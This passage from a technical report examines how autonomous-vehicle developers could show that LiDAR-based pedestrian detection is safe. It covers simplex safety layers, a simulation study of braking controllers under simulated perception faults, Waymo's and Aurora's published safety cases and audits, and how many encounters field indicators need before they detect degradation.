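- By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the LiDAR's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, or from 100 m to 1 m.
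- The proof doesn't cover the steps that suppress false alarms. Bansal and colleagues report some extra braking in simulation but no rate of false stops.
- The layer doesn't intervene once Apollo has reported the obstacle. They list the Tempe crash as a motivation, but Uber's system had detected the woman and misjudged her path, so this rule would probably not have braked for her.

A company that has to choose should therefore start with the check if it worries about people the detector never finds, and with certificates if it worries about borderline detections. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing (2023)* makes a similar choice for air taxis, using a geometric LiDAR algorithm in its safety layer because software there must allow complete logical analysis.

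### Safety controllers with faulty perception

An emergency braking controller can't compensate for objects the detector misses if it relies on that same detector to find them. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tests this in simulation for automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. The study altered the detector's output to imitate the effects of attacks rather than staging real ones.

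The controllers had no collisions in normal highway, stop-and-go, cut-in and parked-vehicle scenarios. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 s on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked 0.6 s late on average. Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and most of those phantoms lasted less than 0.3 s.

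Slowing down when perception became unstable reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and made journeys 6.8% longer. False braking fell by 63.7% when an obstacle had to appear in three consecutive frames before the car made an emergency stop. At ten frames a second, however, waiting for two more frames means a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 m before it brakes for a real person.

These results concern vehicles, and the controller's settings wouldn't suit the pedestrian case. The controller brakes when a collision is 1.2 s away, which is 16.7 m from a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h. With the braking assumed for a dry street, the car needs 23 m to stop, so it would hit the person at about 31 km/h even with perfect perception. Claim 2 therefore needs its own tests, whatever the detector's recall.

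### What Waymo and Aurora publish

Waymo's 2025 paper lists twelve criteria for approving a release. They build on the layered approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which treats hardware, driving behaviour and operations separately. One criterion covers driving near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Another compares the car's collision avoidance with a reference driver's in conflicts that other people start.

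A recall requirement for a detector is not one of the twelve, but it would fit under verification, where every requirement needs a measurable test and any risk above "very low" from an unmet requirement goes to risk management. The paper deliberately gives no numerical targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo evaluates but not how good the result has to be.

Aurora's report gives more detail about perception. Specialists label objects in real recordings, and engineers use the labeled recordings to test each new version of the perception software. Aurora's chart of pedestrian encounters shows none on public roads with a person lying in a lane, so the company stages such cases on test tracks. The staged tests are sensible evidence for this rare group of pedestrians, although the report doesn't give the recall for it.

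Waymo's criteria and Aurora's account of perception testing do not mention formal robustness certificates. Aurora's term "Verifiable AI" refers to a planner that combines machine learning with fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) bases decisions about new driverless milestones on road tests, track tests, simulation and verification of safety-critical systems. The companies may use certificates internally, but these documents provide no precedent for relying on certificates.

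Outside auditors have examined both Waymo's and Aurora's safety cases. Peña told the Senate that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had found Waymo's safety-case programme consistent with ISO 15026 and industry best practices. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case in 2026. It reviewed the whole structure, checked a sample of claims that it chose itself, and found them well supported. Aurora paid for the audit, and its chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the announcement says he has no influence on reports. Checking only a sample can also miss poorly supported claims. If 5% of claims had poor evidence, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them 36% of the time.

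### Safety performance indicators

After release, the company needs field measurements that show when claim 3 or 4 is failing. Aurora gives hard braking as an example of such a safety performance indicator. One hard stop may be good driving, but the company should investigate if the rate rises.

The pedestrian claim has more direct indicators: the distance at which the tracker confirms each person, the longest gap in each track, and how often a camera or the geometric check finds someone the LiDAR detector missed. A car can record all of these without a collision. The table shows how many encounters are needed for a 95% chance of an alarm if the rate has risen as shown, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

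| Indicator | Expected rate | Rate if the claim is failing | Needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person in one randomly chosen frame between 31 and 38 m | 2% | 4% | 850 encounters |
| Tracker confirms the person too late or loses the track | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6,300 encounters |
| The same | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 170,000 encounters |
| Collision caused by LiDAR misses | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours | 6.3 million hours |

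The first row gives the best early warning. If misses are independent, doubling the miss rate from 2% to 4% makes late confirmation about eight times as common, and the company can notice the doubling after 850 encounters. The average miss rate can still hide a small group of pedestrians whom the detector never finds. If they make up 1% of pedestrians, the company needs about 630 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least three of them, provided that another sensor finds them.

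Collisions come far too late to serve as a warning. At 50 km/h, 6.3 million hours is nearly 200 million miles, close to the 220 million driverless miles that Waymo (2026) had analysed by March. Those miles are good evidence about the whole vehicle, and Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than with human drivers. But the cars also have cameras and radar, so the crash record can't show whether the LiDAR detector is getting worse. Even for the whole vehicle, the counts are small. One set of Waymo figures lists five pedestrian injury crashes, against a human benchmark of 66. If Waymo's rate doubled over the next equal distance, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the change only about half the time.

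Fleet size determines how quickly the other indicators work. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If one ride in ten includes a suitable pedestrian encounter, Waymo would collect 170,000 encounters in about four weeks. At the same rate, a company with 4,000 rides a week would need about eight years, so it has to rely on the frame-level indicator and on staged tests.

The company also has to monitor what the car does after it detects something, because an indicator that counts only missed detections would not register a wrong response to a correct detection. In May 2026, for example, Waymo filed a recall because, on faster roads, its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
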